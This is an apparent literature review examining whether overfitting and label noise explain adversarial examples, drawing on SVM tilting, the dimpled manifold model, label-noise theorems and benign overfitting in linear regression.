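An upright boundary at x = 0 is far from the two ordinary points but misclassifies the two odd ones. A boundary that classifies all four correctly has to give z more than five times as much weight as x, and the classes are very close together along z. The hard-margin SVM tilts the boundary by 89.5° to keep the odd points as far from it as possible, which leaves the ordinary points a hundred times closer to it than they were to the upright one. Tanay and Griffin compare the effect to "data piling", which statisticians had described in small samples of high-dimensional data.

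In their other experiment, they trained SVMs on real images, the 28 by 28 pixel handwritten 3s and 7s from the MNIST digit collection, at seven levels of regularisation. The deviation angle rose from 0.048 of a right angle at the strongest level to 0.92 at the weakest. Test error was lowest at the middle level. At the three weakest levels, training error approached zero while test error rose, which is overfitting in the ordinary sense.

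The weight vectors also changed as we would expect if the boundary were tilting. Tanay and Griffin sorted the directions at right angles to the line between the centroids by how much the training images vary along them. Under stronger regularisation, the boundary tilted mostly towards directions of high variance. When the SVM began to overfit, the boundary began to tilt mostly towards directions of low variance. It never tilted towards directions in which the images don't vary at all, because that can't help fit any training image.

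Some of the deviation came with better accuracy. The angle rose almost linearly from one level to the next. If the rise were exactly linear, the most accurate SVM would have a deviation of about 0.48, and the centroids would be 72% as far from its boundary as from the nearest-centroid boundary. At a deviation of 0.92, they are only about 13% as far. By this estimate, overfitting accounts for most, but not all, of the lost distance.

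Tanay and Griffin's taxonomy reflects this by dividing adversarial examples into three types. Type 0 examples affect the nearest-centroid classifier. Type 1 examples affect classifiers that deviate from it by no more than the most accurate linear classifier does, so avoiding them means giving up some accuracy. Type 2 examples affect classifiers that deviate further, and Tanay and Griffin attribute them to overfitting. If they are right, suitable regularisation should remove type 2 examples without reducing accuracy.

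### Why regularisation failed after whitening

Regularisation worked on MNIST only when the SVM received raw pixel values. Tanay and Griffin repeated the experiment after rescaling the inputs in two standard ways and chose the regularisation level that performed best. Normalising each pixel gave a test error of 1.2% and a deviation angle of 0.95 of a right angle, larger than for any SVM on raw pixels. Whitening, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, gave a test error of 1.5% and a deviation of 1.00. The whitened SVM's adversarial examples were at a pixel distance of around 10⁻¹⁸ from the original images, so even random noise could change its predictions.

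ℓ2 regularisation penalises long weight vectors. On raw pixels this discourages tilting the boundary, because a direction with a standard deviation of 0.001 needs a weight of 1,000 to change typical scores by 1. Whitening stretches that direction a thousandfold, so a weight of 1 is enough and the penalty is small. But the attacker still changes raw pixels, for which the effective weight is 1,000. In the whitened SVM, the dominant weights were in directions where the images varied only slightly, and only because of rounding errors.

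Both rescaled SVMs were slightly more accurate on test images than the SVMs trained on raw pixels. If overfitting means doing worse on new data, it can't explain why the rescaled SVMs had so much shorter margins. In these experiments, overfitting was enough to bring the boundary close to the data, but it wasn't necessary.

Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that adversarial examples for deep networks are also of type 2 and result from a non-linear kind of tilting. Their evidence was that the changes that fooled GoogLeNet were faint and noise-like, similar to those that fooled the overfitted SVMs. They did not test the idea on a deep network, and they said that nobody yet knew how to regularise one effectively, or whether it was possible.

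### Directions that the training data leave open

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers an explanation that allows for curved boundaries and doesn't require overfitting. It models each class as a manifold, which is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. A manifold's codimension is the number of dimensions in the surrounding space minus the number in the manifold. A curve in three-dimensional space has a codimension of 2, because two independent directions lead off it at every point.

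To be robust to perturbations of size up to ε, a classifier must correctly classify every point within ε of the data manifold. These points form a tube around the manifold, and the tube has as many dimensions as the input space. A network can classify the entire manifold correctly and still misclassify most of the tube, because all its training examples lie on the manifold.

One of their formulas limits how much of the tube a training set can cover. Suppose the data fill a flat, two-dimensional patch, and the training examples form a grid just dense enough for balls of radius ε around them to cover the patch. A classifier that is correct inside every ball then classifies every natural input correctly. In d dimensions, however, the balls fill at most π/d of the tube, which is about 3% for 100 dimensions and 0.1% for CIFAR-10's 3,072.

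Whether a classifier goes wrong in the rest of the tube depends on how it extends its predictions beyond the training data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, extends them safely if the examples are dense enough:

1. Let the manifolds of different classes be at least 2r apart, so that the best possible boundary has a margin of r.
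2. Let every point on a manifold have a training example of its own class within a distance g.
3. An attacked input within ε of its own manifold is then at most ε + g from a training example of its own class.
4. The same input is at least 2r − ε from every training example of another class.
5. The classifier is therefore right if g ≤ 2(r − ε).

With r = 1 and ε = 0.5, it is enough for every point on the manifold to have a training example within 1 unit, whatever the codimension. Nearest-neighbour classifiers interpolate, so interpolation alone doesn't bring the boundary close to the data, at least when all the labels are correct.

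Khoury and Hadfield-Menell sampled 1,000 training points from each of two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, so the best possible margin was 1. They then added more and more dimensions in which every point had the value zero. These dimensions added no information or noise, but networks trained on this data became steadily less robust to two gradient attacks, on average over 20 training runs. A nearest-neighbour classifier still correctly labelled the adversarial examples made against the networks. This is an easier test than attacking the nearest-neighbour classifier directly, though the theorem also covers direct attacks.

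A boundary that is ideal for one norm can be poor for another, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also object to a loose use of the word "overfitting". Schott and colleagues had written that a network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks "overfits" to that norm, because its accuracy dropped to 35% under ℓ2 attacks. For two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 3 in 500 dimensions, the best ℓ2 boundary is 1 unit from both spheres. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, the best ℓ∞ boundary comes within about 0.12 units of the inner sphere in ℓ2. A learner that found that boundary would have this short ℓ2 margin even with unlimited data.

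A network can have short margins because it is too simple, which is the opposite problem to overfitting. Many networks have boundaries made of flat pieces. Three straight pieces are enough to separate concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3. To stay at least 0.9 units from both circles, the boundary needs at least eight pieces, because it has to follow the gap more closely.

### The dimpled manifold model

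Codimension explains why adversarial examples can exist, but not why training would put the boundary so close to the data. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a mechanism for this. In a three-dimensional analogy, the image manifold is a horizontal sheet inside a box, with images of cats and dogs scattered across it.

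1. At the start of training, the boundary has a random orientation. It passes above the sheet in some places and below it in others.
2. Where the boundary is above the sheet, the network gives every image the same label, so only one of the two classes is misclassified. Correcting those errors moves the boundary down. Where the boundary is below the sheet, the corrections move it up.
3. After a few epochs, the boundary lies almost along the sheet. Shamir and colleagues call this phase clinging.
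4. In a slower phase, dimpling, the boundary develops shallow bumps, so that it passes just below the cats and just above the dogs.

The dimples can be shallow if the scores change steeply as an image moves off the sheet. In this model, that steepness makes the network easy to train, but it also shortens the margins and so makes the network easy to attack. The attack moves an image off the sheet rather than towards the images of the other class, which would explain why the change looks like noise instead of a faint dog. This doesn't require overfitting, because the corrections would pull the boundary in from both sides even if every label were right and the training set were very large.

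Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks, with data on a line in two dimensions or on a plane in three. For a CIFAR-10 network, they tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary. It fell rapidly in the first few epochs, then fluctuated without falling further. Overfitting that builds up late in training should also shorten margins late. However, the boundary was already quite close to the images before training began, and an average can hide changes at a particular perturbation budget.

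They also checked whether adversarial perturbations point away from the manifold. They estimated where the manifold lies using autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. They then split each perturbation into a part along the estimated manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In the table, the length ratio is the length of the whole perturbation divided by the length of the part along the manifold, so a higher ratio means a more perpendicular perturbation. The last column shows how much further an attack had to go when it could only move along the manifold.

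| Dataset | Dimensions of the estimated manifold | Length ratio for a random direction | Measured length ratio | Share of the effect from the part along the manifold | Distance when confined to the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 8% | 3.6 times as far |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4% | 6.2 times as far |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2% | 5.7 times as far |

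In Shamir and colleagues' measurements, directions along the manifold supply only 2–8% of an attack's effect. They conclude that networks mainly use directions off the manifold, but the manifold's low dimension alone would produce similarly small shares. If a network's gradient pointed in a random direction, the part along the manifold would supply about 2% of the effect on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. On MNIST and ImageNet, the measured perturbations were less perpendicular to the manifold than random directions are. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because even a linear classifier works on it.

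The estimate of the manifold was rough, too. On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt images were on average 7.9 units from the originals, while an unrestricted attack had to move an image only about 0.3 units. The autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet covered only two classes each.

Other published results are evidence against the view that all adversarial examples lie off the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), studied data on two concentric spheres with 499-dimensional surfaces in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction led off the data. They concluded that adversarial examples occur on the manifold, though Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that the training points covered the spheres only sparsely. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reviews experiments on images in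 which most adversarial examples were off the manifold but some were on it. The experimenters regarded those on the manifold as ordinary generalisation errors. Overfitting could well contribute to these errors, since they occur on possible natural images.

*Discussion and Author Responses*, an exchange about a rival theory, raises a further objection. It describes a specially modified dataset as a counterexample to any claim that some feature of standard training causes adversarial examples regardless of the data. The exchange predates the dimpled manifold model, which does depend on the data having few dimensions, so the objection is not decisive. Shamir and colleagues leave open why the same adversarial example often fools several networks with different structures and training data.

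### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, a co-author of the dimpled manifold paper, later proved with Yehudai and Vardi that a simple network has large gradients off the data. Their network has one layer of m hidden neurons:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(wᵢ·x, 0)

The sign of N(x) gives the predicted class. Each neuron has a vector of input weights wᵢ and an output weight uᵢ. The input weights start at random and change during training, while the output weight stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. The data lie exactly in a flat subspace, and ℓ of the d input dimensions are at right angles to it.

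The proof uses the fact that each step of gradient descent changes wᵢ by adding multiples of training inputs. These inputs all lie in the subspace, so their sum does too. Training therefore never changes the part of wᵢ at right angles to the subspace, which keeps its random initial value.

Those leftover weights have no effect on natural inputs, but they do respond to an attack. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the part of the gradient at right angles to the data has a length of at least

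√(k·ℓ / (2·m·d))

where k is the number of neurons active for the input in question. If half the neurons are active and 93% of the dimensions are off the data, roughly as in CIFAR-10, the bound is about 0.48. Training, meanwhile, more or less stops once the network's outputs are moderately large, because the loss is then almost flat. For the training examples with the smallest outputs, a change much shorter than the input itself should then be enough to reverse the prediction.

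A large gradient doesn't guarantee that such a change exists, since the gradient may shrink as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that it exists. They construct a direction, at right angles to the data, that raises the input to every neuron with a negative output weight without raising it for any neuron with a positive one. Moving far enough in this direction turns a positive prediction negative, and moving far enough the opposite way turns a negative prediction positive. The same direction works for every input, though the distance needed varies.

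This second theorem applies only when ℓ is at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden neurons for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. Melamed and colleagues describe this requirement as a limitation of their proof technique. The theorem about gradients has no such limit on the number of neurons. The second theorem's bound on the size of the change is loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and have the required sign, the change can be up to about 45 times the network's output, while a CIFAR-sized input with values around 1 has a length of only 55. The gap between the change and the input's length becomes wide only when the number of dimensions is much larger.

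Neither proof depends on overfitting. The theorems make no assumption about the number of training examples or the accuracy of their labels, and the large gradients come from weights that training never changed. A network could classify every natural input correctly and still have these gradients, and collecting more data from the same subspace wouldn't reduce them. Tanay and Griffin's mechanism is nearly the reverse. Their SVMs tilted towards directions in which the data varied slightly, because doing so helped to fit the training set, and never towards directions in which the data didn't vary at all. The network's weights point in directions without variation only because of their initial values.

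Regularisation helps in both cases, but for different reasons. In the SVMs, the penalty outweighs the benefit of fitting the corrupted images. In Melamed and colleagues' network, an ℓ2 penalty shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and fitting the data never increases the leftover weights again. If the shrinkage is 0.01% per step, less than 1% of their original size remains after 50,000 steps. Starting from smaller random weights has a similar effect. So even when regularisation lengthens margins in an experiment, overfitting may not be what shortened them.

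Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network, using MNIST images reduced to their 32 main directions. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by increasingly large factors increased the distance that attacks had to move an image off the data, but had almost no effect on attacks confined to the directions of the data.

Real images don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. The 2,856 directions of CIFAR-10 outside the top 216 still contain 5% of the variance, so training changes the weights there too. Both the leftover weights and Tanay and Griffin's tilting could shorten margins in the same network. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when small adversarial perturbations exist at right angles to a curved manifold.

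## Does memorising mislabelled examples make a network easy to attack?

A nearest-neighbour classifier can resist attacks when its training examples are dense enough and all correctly labelled. Wrong labels remove that protection. Suppose a mango buyer records one soft, brown mango as bad when it is actually good. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar recorded mango then predicts "bad" for every new mango that resembles this one more than any other. A good mango that is slightly more similar to a correctly labelled good one gets the right prediction, but a small change in its measured colour can make the mislabelled mango its closest match.

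Any classifier that fits a wrong label can be attacked at nearby inputs that it gets right. Let z be a mislabelled training example, and let x be a nearby input of the same true class that the classifier labels correctly. The classifier gives x and z different labels, so the decision boundary must cross the line between them. The margin of x is therefore at most the distance from x to z, and an attacker allowed to move x that far can replace it with z. Test accuracy may hardly fall, because the region of wrong predictions around z can be tiny.

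The most direct version of the overfitting account is that memorising mislabelled examples makes a network easy to attack. This would also explain the pockets of error that Szegedy and colleagues suggested, since each memorised mistake would create one. The damage depends on how many inputs are close enough to such a mistake for an attack to reach it.

### A theorem for clustered data

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?*, proved that a low rate of label noise can expose most inputs if the data form dense clusters. Their theorem is about two classes and uses these quantities:

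- ζ is a finite set of points, and |ζ| is the number of points in it. Around each point lies a ball of radius ρ, in whichever norm the attacker's budget uses. Each ball contains inputs of only one class.
- c₁ is a share of the data. A random input falls in at least one of the balls with probability c₁ or more.
- c₂ measures how evenly the balls share the data. Each ball contains a random input with probability at least c₂/|ζ|.
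- η is the noise rate, the probability that a training example has the wrong label. Mistakes occur independently of each other.
- m is the number of training examples.
- δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.

The theorem requires

m ≥ (|ζ| / (η·c₂)) · ln(|ζ| / δ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels then has an adversarial error of at least c₁ at a budget of 2ρ. The proof is short:

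1. A training example falls in a given ball and has the wrong label with probability at least η·c₂/|ζ|.
2. The probability that none of the m examples does so is at most (1 − η·c₂/|ζ|)ᵐ, which is less than exp(−m·η·c₂/|ζ|).
3. If m meets the requirement, this is at most δ/|ζ|. Adding up over all |ζ| balls, the probability that any ball lacks a mislabelled example is at most δ.
4. If no ball lacks one, an attacker can start from any input in any ball and move to a mislabelled example of the same true class. Two points in a ball are never more than 2ρ apart.

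With 100 balls, c₁ = c₂ = 0.9, a noise rate of 1% and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 84,500 training examples, which is 100/0.009 (about 11,100) multiplied by the logarithm of 2,000 (about 7.6). With that many examples, at least 90% of inputs are open to attack at a budget of 2ρ, even though 99% of the training labels are correct.

Smaller training sets also expose many inputs. The next table assumes that the balls don't overlap and that each contains 0.9% of the data.

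| Training examples | Mislabelled examples | Mislabelled examples per ball | Inputs exposed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.09 | at least 8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.9 | at least 53% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 2.7 | at least 84% |
| 84,500 | 845 | 7.6 | at least 90% |

More data makes this worse, because at a constant noise rate every ball contains more mislabelled examples. In regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) describes a similar "curse of sample size" for models that fit their training data exactly. Models that fit the data more loosely can still come close to the best possible robustness. The paper proves its result but doesn't repeat the earlier experiments on images.

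Low test error does not protect a classifier from attack. Sanyal and colleagues describe a classifier that is right everywhere except at the mislabelled training examples. If inputs vary continuously, its test error is zero because those points have probability zero, like the rational numbers in Tanay and Griffin's comparison. The theorem still applies to this classifier, and in the example above at least 90% of inputs can be attacked.

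### Dropping the clusters

Paleka and Sanyal (2022) object in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* that real images may not form dense balls of a single class. They found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes aren't much further apart than images of the same class. They also proved a more general theorem that doesn't require such balls.

Choose any closed and bounded region C of input space, and let μ(C) be the probability that a random input falls in it. Let N be the covering number of C, which is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ that together cover it. If

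m ≥ (8N / (μ(C)·η)) · ln(2N / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4 at a budget of 2ρ. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so any collection of images fits inside such a region.

The factor of a quarter comes from two steps in the proof, each of which keeps at least half of what it starts with. The first step keeps only the more common class in C, which accounts for at least half of μ(C). The second discards every ball that contains less than 1/(2N) of that class. There are at most N such balls, so together they contain less than half of the class, and the remaining balls contain at least half. Each remaining ball contains enough of the class to include a mislabelled example if m is large enough. The proof allows a ball to contain inputs of both classes, because a mislabelled example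 of the more common class still makes nearby inputs of that class vulnerable to attack.

For the 100 balls in the earlier example, this theorem requires about 737,000 training examples and guarantees an adversarial error of only 22.5%. Its advantage appears when the data are spread unevenly across the balls. If one ball contained only 0.01% of the data, c₂ would fall to 0.01 and Sanyal and colleagues' theorem would require about 7.6 million examples, while the newer theorem would still require about 737,000.

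The guarantee depends heavily on the choice of C. Suppose 40% of the data fall in a small cube that a single ball can cover, and the rest are spread thinly through a space of thousands of dimensions. If C is that cube, N is 1, and about 7,400 training examples at 1% noise guarantee an adversarial error of 10%. Guaranteeing 25% would require covering the whole space, which could take more examples than anyone could collect.

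### Experiments with added label noise

Sanyal and colleagues began with an artificial problem in which they could control how easily a network memorised mistakes. They took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, and made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to one or the other. They then flipped some of the labels and trained a small network, aiming for zero training error. They attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that increase the network's loss and, after each step, trims the total change to fit a budget, in this case 64/255 in ℓ∞.

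| Variance of the pixel noise | Did the network memorise the wrong labels? | Test error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | Low | Low |
| 0.3 | Partly, at higher rates of label noise | Very low | Rose rapidly once memorising began |
| 0.5 | Yes | Rose | Rose more steeply |

At the lowest variance, the images of each digit were so alike that the network couldn't distinguish the mislabelled ones from the rest, and wrong labels in the training data did little harm. At a variance of 0.3, it could distinguish some of them, and its adversarial error rose while its test error barely changed. The rise in adversarial error therefore came from fitting the wrong labels.

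Comparing a network at two stages of training also suggests that memorising mislabelled examples increases vulnerability. After 20 iterations, the network had learned to separate the correctly labelled images but had not yet fitted the mislabelled ones. After 160 iterations, it had fitted both and had far more adversarial examples. Stopping training early can therefore reduce vulnerability by preventing the network from memorising noise, although other properties of the network also change between 20 and 160 iterations.

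Sanyal and colleagues repeated the experiment on the full MNIST dataset with a convolutional network, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19. They gave random labels to a chosen share of the training images. In every case, adversarial error rose sharply with the share of random labels, while test error grew much more slowly.

Paleka and Sanyal estimated from the DenseNet121 results that adversarial error reached about 80% with 70% label noise and a perturbation budget of 0.001, and also with 10% noise and a budget of 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the larger budget is about 1/255, small enough to reveal differences that the usual budget of 8/255 would probably hide.

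PGD relies on gradients, so gradient masking may have caused it to miss more adversarial examples in the networks trained on clean labels than in those trained on noisy labels. Part of the measured rise in vulnerability could then come from PGD working better on the networks with noisy labels. Testing both groups with an ensemble of attacks, such as AutoAttack, could help check this.

### Why the theorems don't explain these results

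The experiments agree with the theorems about the direction of the effect, but the theorems require far more data than the experiments used. The MNIST experiment had 50,000 training images. Let C be the cube of all possible MNIST images, with 784 pixels between 0 and 1, and let the attacker's budget be 0.2 in ℓ∞. Each ball is then a cube with sides of 0.2, and five span each dimension, so covering C takes 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Paleka and Sanyal's rough estimate of the required sample is even larger, at 10⁷⁸⁴.

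Real digits occupy only a small part of that cube, so a better choice of C would lower the number. Paleka and Sanyal therefore asked what dimension the data would need to have for their theorem to fit the CIFAR-10 results. In k dimensions, the number of balls is proportional to 1/budgetᵏ, so quadrupling the budget should offset a cut in the noise rate by a factor of 4ᵏ. In the DenseNet121 results, this offset a cut from 70% to 10%, a factor of 7. Solving 4ᵏ = 7 gives k ≈ 1.4. But CIFAR-10 images vary in far more than two directions, so the theorem can't explain this pattern.

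Even in the artificial problem with two digits, attackers couldn't have reached a mislabelled image directly. At a variance of 0.3, two noisy copies of the same digit differ by more than 64/255 on hundreds of their 784 pixels, but an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255 doesn't allow any pixel to change by more than that. Sanyal and colleagues found the adversarial examples close to mislabelled training images, but they measured closeness in the network's internal features, not in pixels. Attacked 0s that the network classified as 1s were close to training 0s labelled 1, so the network had mapped images that were far apart in input space to similar features.

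Paleka and Sanyal proved that a much sharper theorem is impossible if it must cover every classifier and every distribution. Their counterexample spreads the data evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds ½, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget below ¼. The training set contains 1.01ᵈ examples, with any noise rate below 100%.

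On this distribution, consider the classifier that is right everywhere except at the mislabelled training examples. An attack can succeed only if the input is close to one of those examples or close to the true border between the classes. Both are rare in high dimensions:

- Two random points on the sphere are nearly always almost at right angles, which puts them about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. That is far beyond a budget of ¼.
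- Nearly all random points have a first coordinate close to zero, so they are well away from the border at ½.

For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the training set could contain about 19 trillion examples, and by the proof's bounds the probability that a new input is open to attack would still be less than one in ten quadrillion. The classifier fits all the noisy labels exactly and is almost perfectly robust.

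A wrongly labelled patch therefore does not fully explain the experiments. Wrong labels must also change the network in a way that leaves inputs vulnerable to attack even when they are much too far from any mislabelled example to be moved directly to one.

### How one wrong label can expose distant inputs

Several classifiers usually fit the same training set, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some of them over others. The classifier on the sphere makes an exception at only one point. Networks trained by gradient descent usually learn smoother functions, so fitting one example can change the scores over a wide area.

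Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a straight line in a plane. Suppose a stretch of the line 100 units long belongs to one class, 10 training examples on it have the wrong label, and an attacker can move an input by up to 0.1. A learner that predicts the wrong class only at the exact positions of those 10 examples is vulnerable only at inputs within 0.1 of one of them, which make up at most 2% of the stretch.

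Another learner surrounds each mislabelled example with a T-shaped region. The stem meets the line only at that example, but the crossbar runs just above the line, within the attacker's budget. If the crossbars are 8 units wide and don't overlap, 80% of the line is beneath them. The two learners make the same predictions for every natural input, but the second is forty times as vulnerable.

An attack on the second learner moves the input off the line, in a direction along which the data don't vary. Paleka and Sanyal note the similarity to the dimpled manifold model, in which the boundary also runs close to the data on either side. In a more extreme case, the flat boundary of Tanay and Griffin's hard-margin SVM moved close to all the images to fit a few corrupted ones.

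In a small experiment, Paleka and Sanyal looked for T-shapes in real networks. They drew 50 points in three dimensions, with very little variation in the third, and labelled them by the first coordinate alone. They then flipped 10% of the labels and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons until it fitted them all. In each of three runs, moving 0.04 units one way along the third coordinate made the network give nearly every point one label, and moving 0.04 units the other way made it give nearly every point the other. Almost any input could therefore be attacked along that coordinate, whereas attacks confined to the first two coordinates could exploit only small areas around the mislabelled points.

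A network trained on 50 points in three dimensions is much simpler than an image classifier, but Paleka and Sanyal conjecture, without proof, that networks with one hidden layer generally behave like this. They expect substantial adversarial error once the training set reaches a size that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of neurons and input dimensions. If they are right, label noise would be dangerous at realistic sample sizes, but the danger would come from how networks fit the noise, not from interpolation alone.

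### Mistakes in the original datasets

Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in two standard datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ordinary networks had fitted the wrong labels. They also trained networks with two methods designed to make them robust, standard adversarial training and a variant called TRADES. Neither kind of robust network predicted the wrong training label for any of the mislabelled images the researchers show.

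That fits the theory, because a robust classifier shouldn't contain patches of wrong predictions, but the evidence may be weaker than it looks. Sanyal and colleagues describe examining the training images that the robust networks misclassified. If they found the mislabelled images this way, the perfect record is partly a result of how they searched, and it doesn't show how many other wrong labels the robust networks had fitted.

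In a further experiment on MNIST, Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of the training images. An ordinary network reached 100% accuracy on the resulting training set, so it fitted the wrong labels too. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 of the training images, 994 of which had wrong labels.

However, the adversarially trained network still fitted 85–88% of the wrong labels. These made up about 13.5% of all the labels, because 15% were randomised and a random label is right one time in ten. Adversarial training makes a network memorise fewer mislabelled examples, but it doesn't prevent memorisation.

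The robust networks also misclassified training images that were unusual but correctly labelled. This is consistent with Feldman's argument that a learner can't distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones, and that it loses some accuracy on similar test images if it doesn't fit the rare ones.

Sanyal and colleagues report that removing noisy labels is not enough to make a network robust, which suggests that label noise is not the main cause of adversarial examples. They suspect that networks also learn poor internal features, which could make them vulnerable even when every label is correct.

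### Random, deliberate and human mistakes

Researchers usually create label noise by mislabelling images chosen at random, which spreads the mistakes evenly over the data. In one kind of poisoning attack, an attacker who can tamper with the training set instead places mislabelled examples where they make as many inputs as possible vulnerable to adversarial attack.

Paleka and Sanyal compared random labelling mistakes with deliberate poisoning by counting the inputs that have a mislabelled training example within the perturbation budget. They proved that random mistakes at the same rate can expose at least half as many inputs as the best poisoning attack, given twice the perturbation budget and a larger training set. The training set must be larger because random mistakes often fall near one another, so it takes many of them to reach every area that a poisoner would target.

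In practice, the difference in harm between poisoning and random label noise can be large, although the paper describes the noise as almost as harmful. Suppose a poisoner adds 500 mislabelled examples to a training set of 50,000 and exposes 80% of inputs to attack. For random mistakes at the same 1% rate, the theorem requires about 1.15 million training examples to guarantee with 95% confidence that 40% of inputs are exposed at twice the perturbation budget. About 11,500 of those examples would have wrong labels, 23 times as many as the poisoner used.

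Labelling mistakes concentrated on rare kinds of image can also do less harm than random ones. Suppose half of all images belong to 10 common kinds and the other half to 10,000 rare kinds, and a mislabelled example exposes only images of its own kind to attack. If 10% of the labels in a training set of 1,000 images are randomly wrong, there are 100 mistakes. About 50 of these fall on the common kinds, roughly five on each, which exposes about half of all images. If all 100 mistakes fall on rare kinds instead, a classifier can fit them while exposing at most 0.5% of images. Paleka and Sanyal prove a general version of this result.

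Paleka and Sanyal argue that human mistakes resemble the second case, since people are more likely to mislabel an unusual image than a typical one. To test this, they used relabelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which three people labelled each image and the majority vote decided the label. About 9% of the resulting labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. For each dataset, they trained one ResNet34 network on the human labels, one on labels with the same rate of random noise, and one on the original labels. They trained each network until it fitted its labels, then attacked it with PGD.

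On both datasets, random noise raised adversarial error more than human mistakes did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. The images that people had mislabelled also had above-average memorisation scores, as we would expect if they were unusual. Human mistakes may also have done less harm because people probably confuse cats with dogs more often than with ships, and fitting a mistake between similar classes may disturb the boundary less. The experiment didn't separate these two explanations.

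The comparison limits what we can infer about ordinary networks from injected noise. Memorising random labels on 10% or more of the images does make a network easier to attack. But if human mistakes in 9% of the labels add so little vulnerability, the mistakes already in CIFAR-10 are unlikely to be the main reason networks trained on it are so easy to attack.

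## Can a model fit noise, predict well and still be fragile?

When researchers added label noise to training sets, networks that fitted the wrong labels became much easier to attack, while their test error rose far less. Linear regression is simple enough for us to calculate both effects and see how this can happen. In regression, "noise" means a random error in each training value.

### Where a linear model can hide noise

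With more input dimensions than training examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. The shortest of them is the minimum-norm interpolator, which gradient descent finds if all the weights start at zero. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) examines when this solution predicts new values almost as well as the best linear rule, even though it has fitted all the noise.

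The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. To fit noise, a model needs weights that have nothing to do with the true relationship. Such weights do a lot of damage in directions where inputs vary widely, but very little where inputs barely vary. Overfitting is benign when there are many more low-variance directions than training examples, so that the model can spread the noise thinly among them. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds this much to the expected squared error:

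σ² · (k\*/n + n/R)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of training examples, k\* is the number of high-variance directions, and R is the effective number of remaining directions. If the remaining directions all have the same variance, R equals their number. The total variance of the inputs must also be small compared with n, or the interpolator underestimates the true weights.

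The theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear and that the inputs, after a suitable rotation, have independent components without heavy tails. Bartlett and colleagues say it doesn't apply directly to deep networks. The choice of interpolator matters too. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can give very different results for interpolators that minimise other norms.

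### A regression with 10,000 spare directions

The numbers in this illustration are chosen for easy arithmetic. There are 100 training examples, and the noise has variance 1. One input direction carries the signal and has a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1. Another k = 10,000 directions each have variance λ = 10⁻⁴ and a true weight of zero.

An input's tail is the part of it in the further directions. The squared length of a tail is about kλ = 1. The tails of two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, because random directions in 10,000 dimensions almost always are. The calculation treats the training tails as exactly perpendicular and exactly 1 unit long.

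1. The model estimates the signal weight at about 1. The errors that remain on the training examples, e₁ to e₁₀₀, are almost entirely noise.
2. To remove error eᵢ, the model adds eᵢ times the tail of example i to its weights. This corrects the prediction for example i and leaves the other 99 predictions unchanged.
3. After all 100 corrections, the squared length of the weights on the further directions is e₁² + … + e₁₀₀², or about 100. For other values of k and λ it is about n/(kλ).
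4. On a new input, these weights add about 100 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.01 to the expected squared error, which is n/k.
5. The weights have a length of about 10, so an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε in their direction moves the prediction by about 10ε.

The uncertainty in the signal weight adds another 0.01, so the expected squared error on new data is about 1.02, compared with 1 for the true weights. The third step agrees with a norm bound in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), which puts the length of the whole weight vector at most at about 11.

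Inputs in this example have a typical length of 1.4, so a perturbation of length 0.1 changes an input by about 7%. Such a perturbation can move the prediction by 1, as much as a typical error in the training values, while the true relationship would change by at most 0.1. Because the model is linear, the same perturbation moves the prediction by the same amount for every input. A random perturbation of the same length typically moves the prediction by only 0.01.

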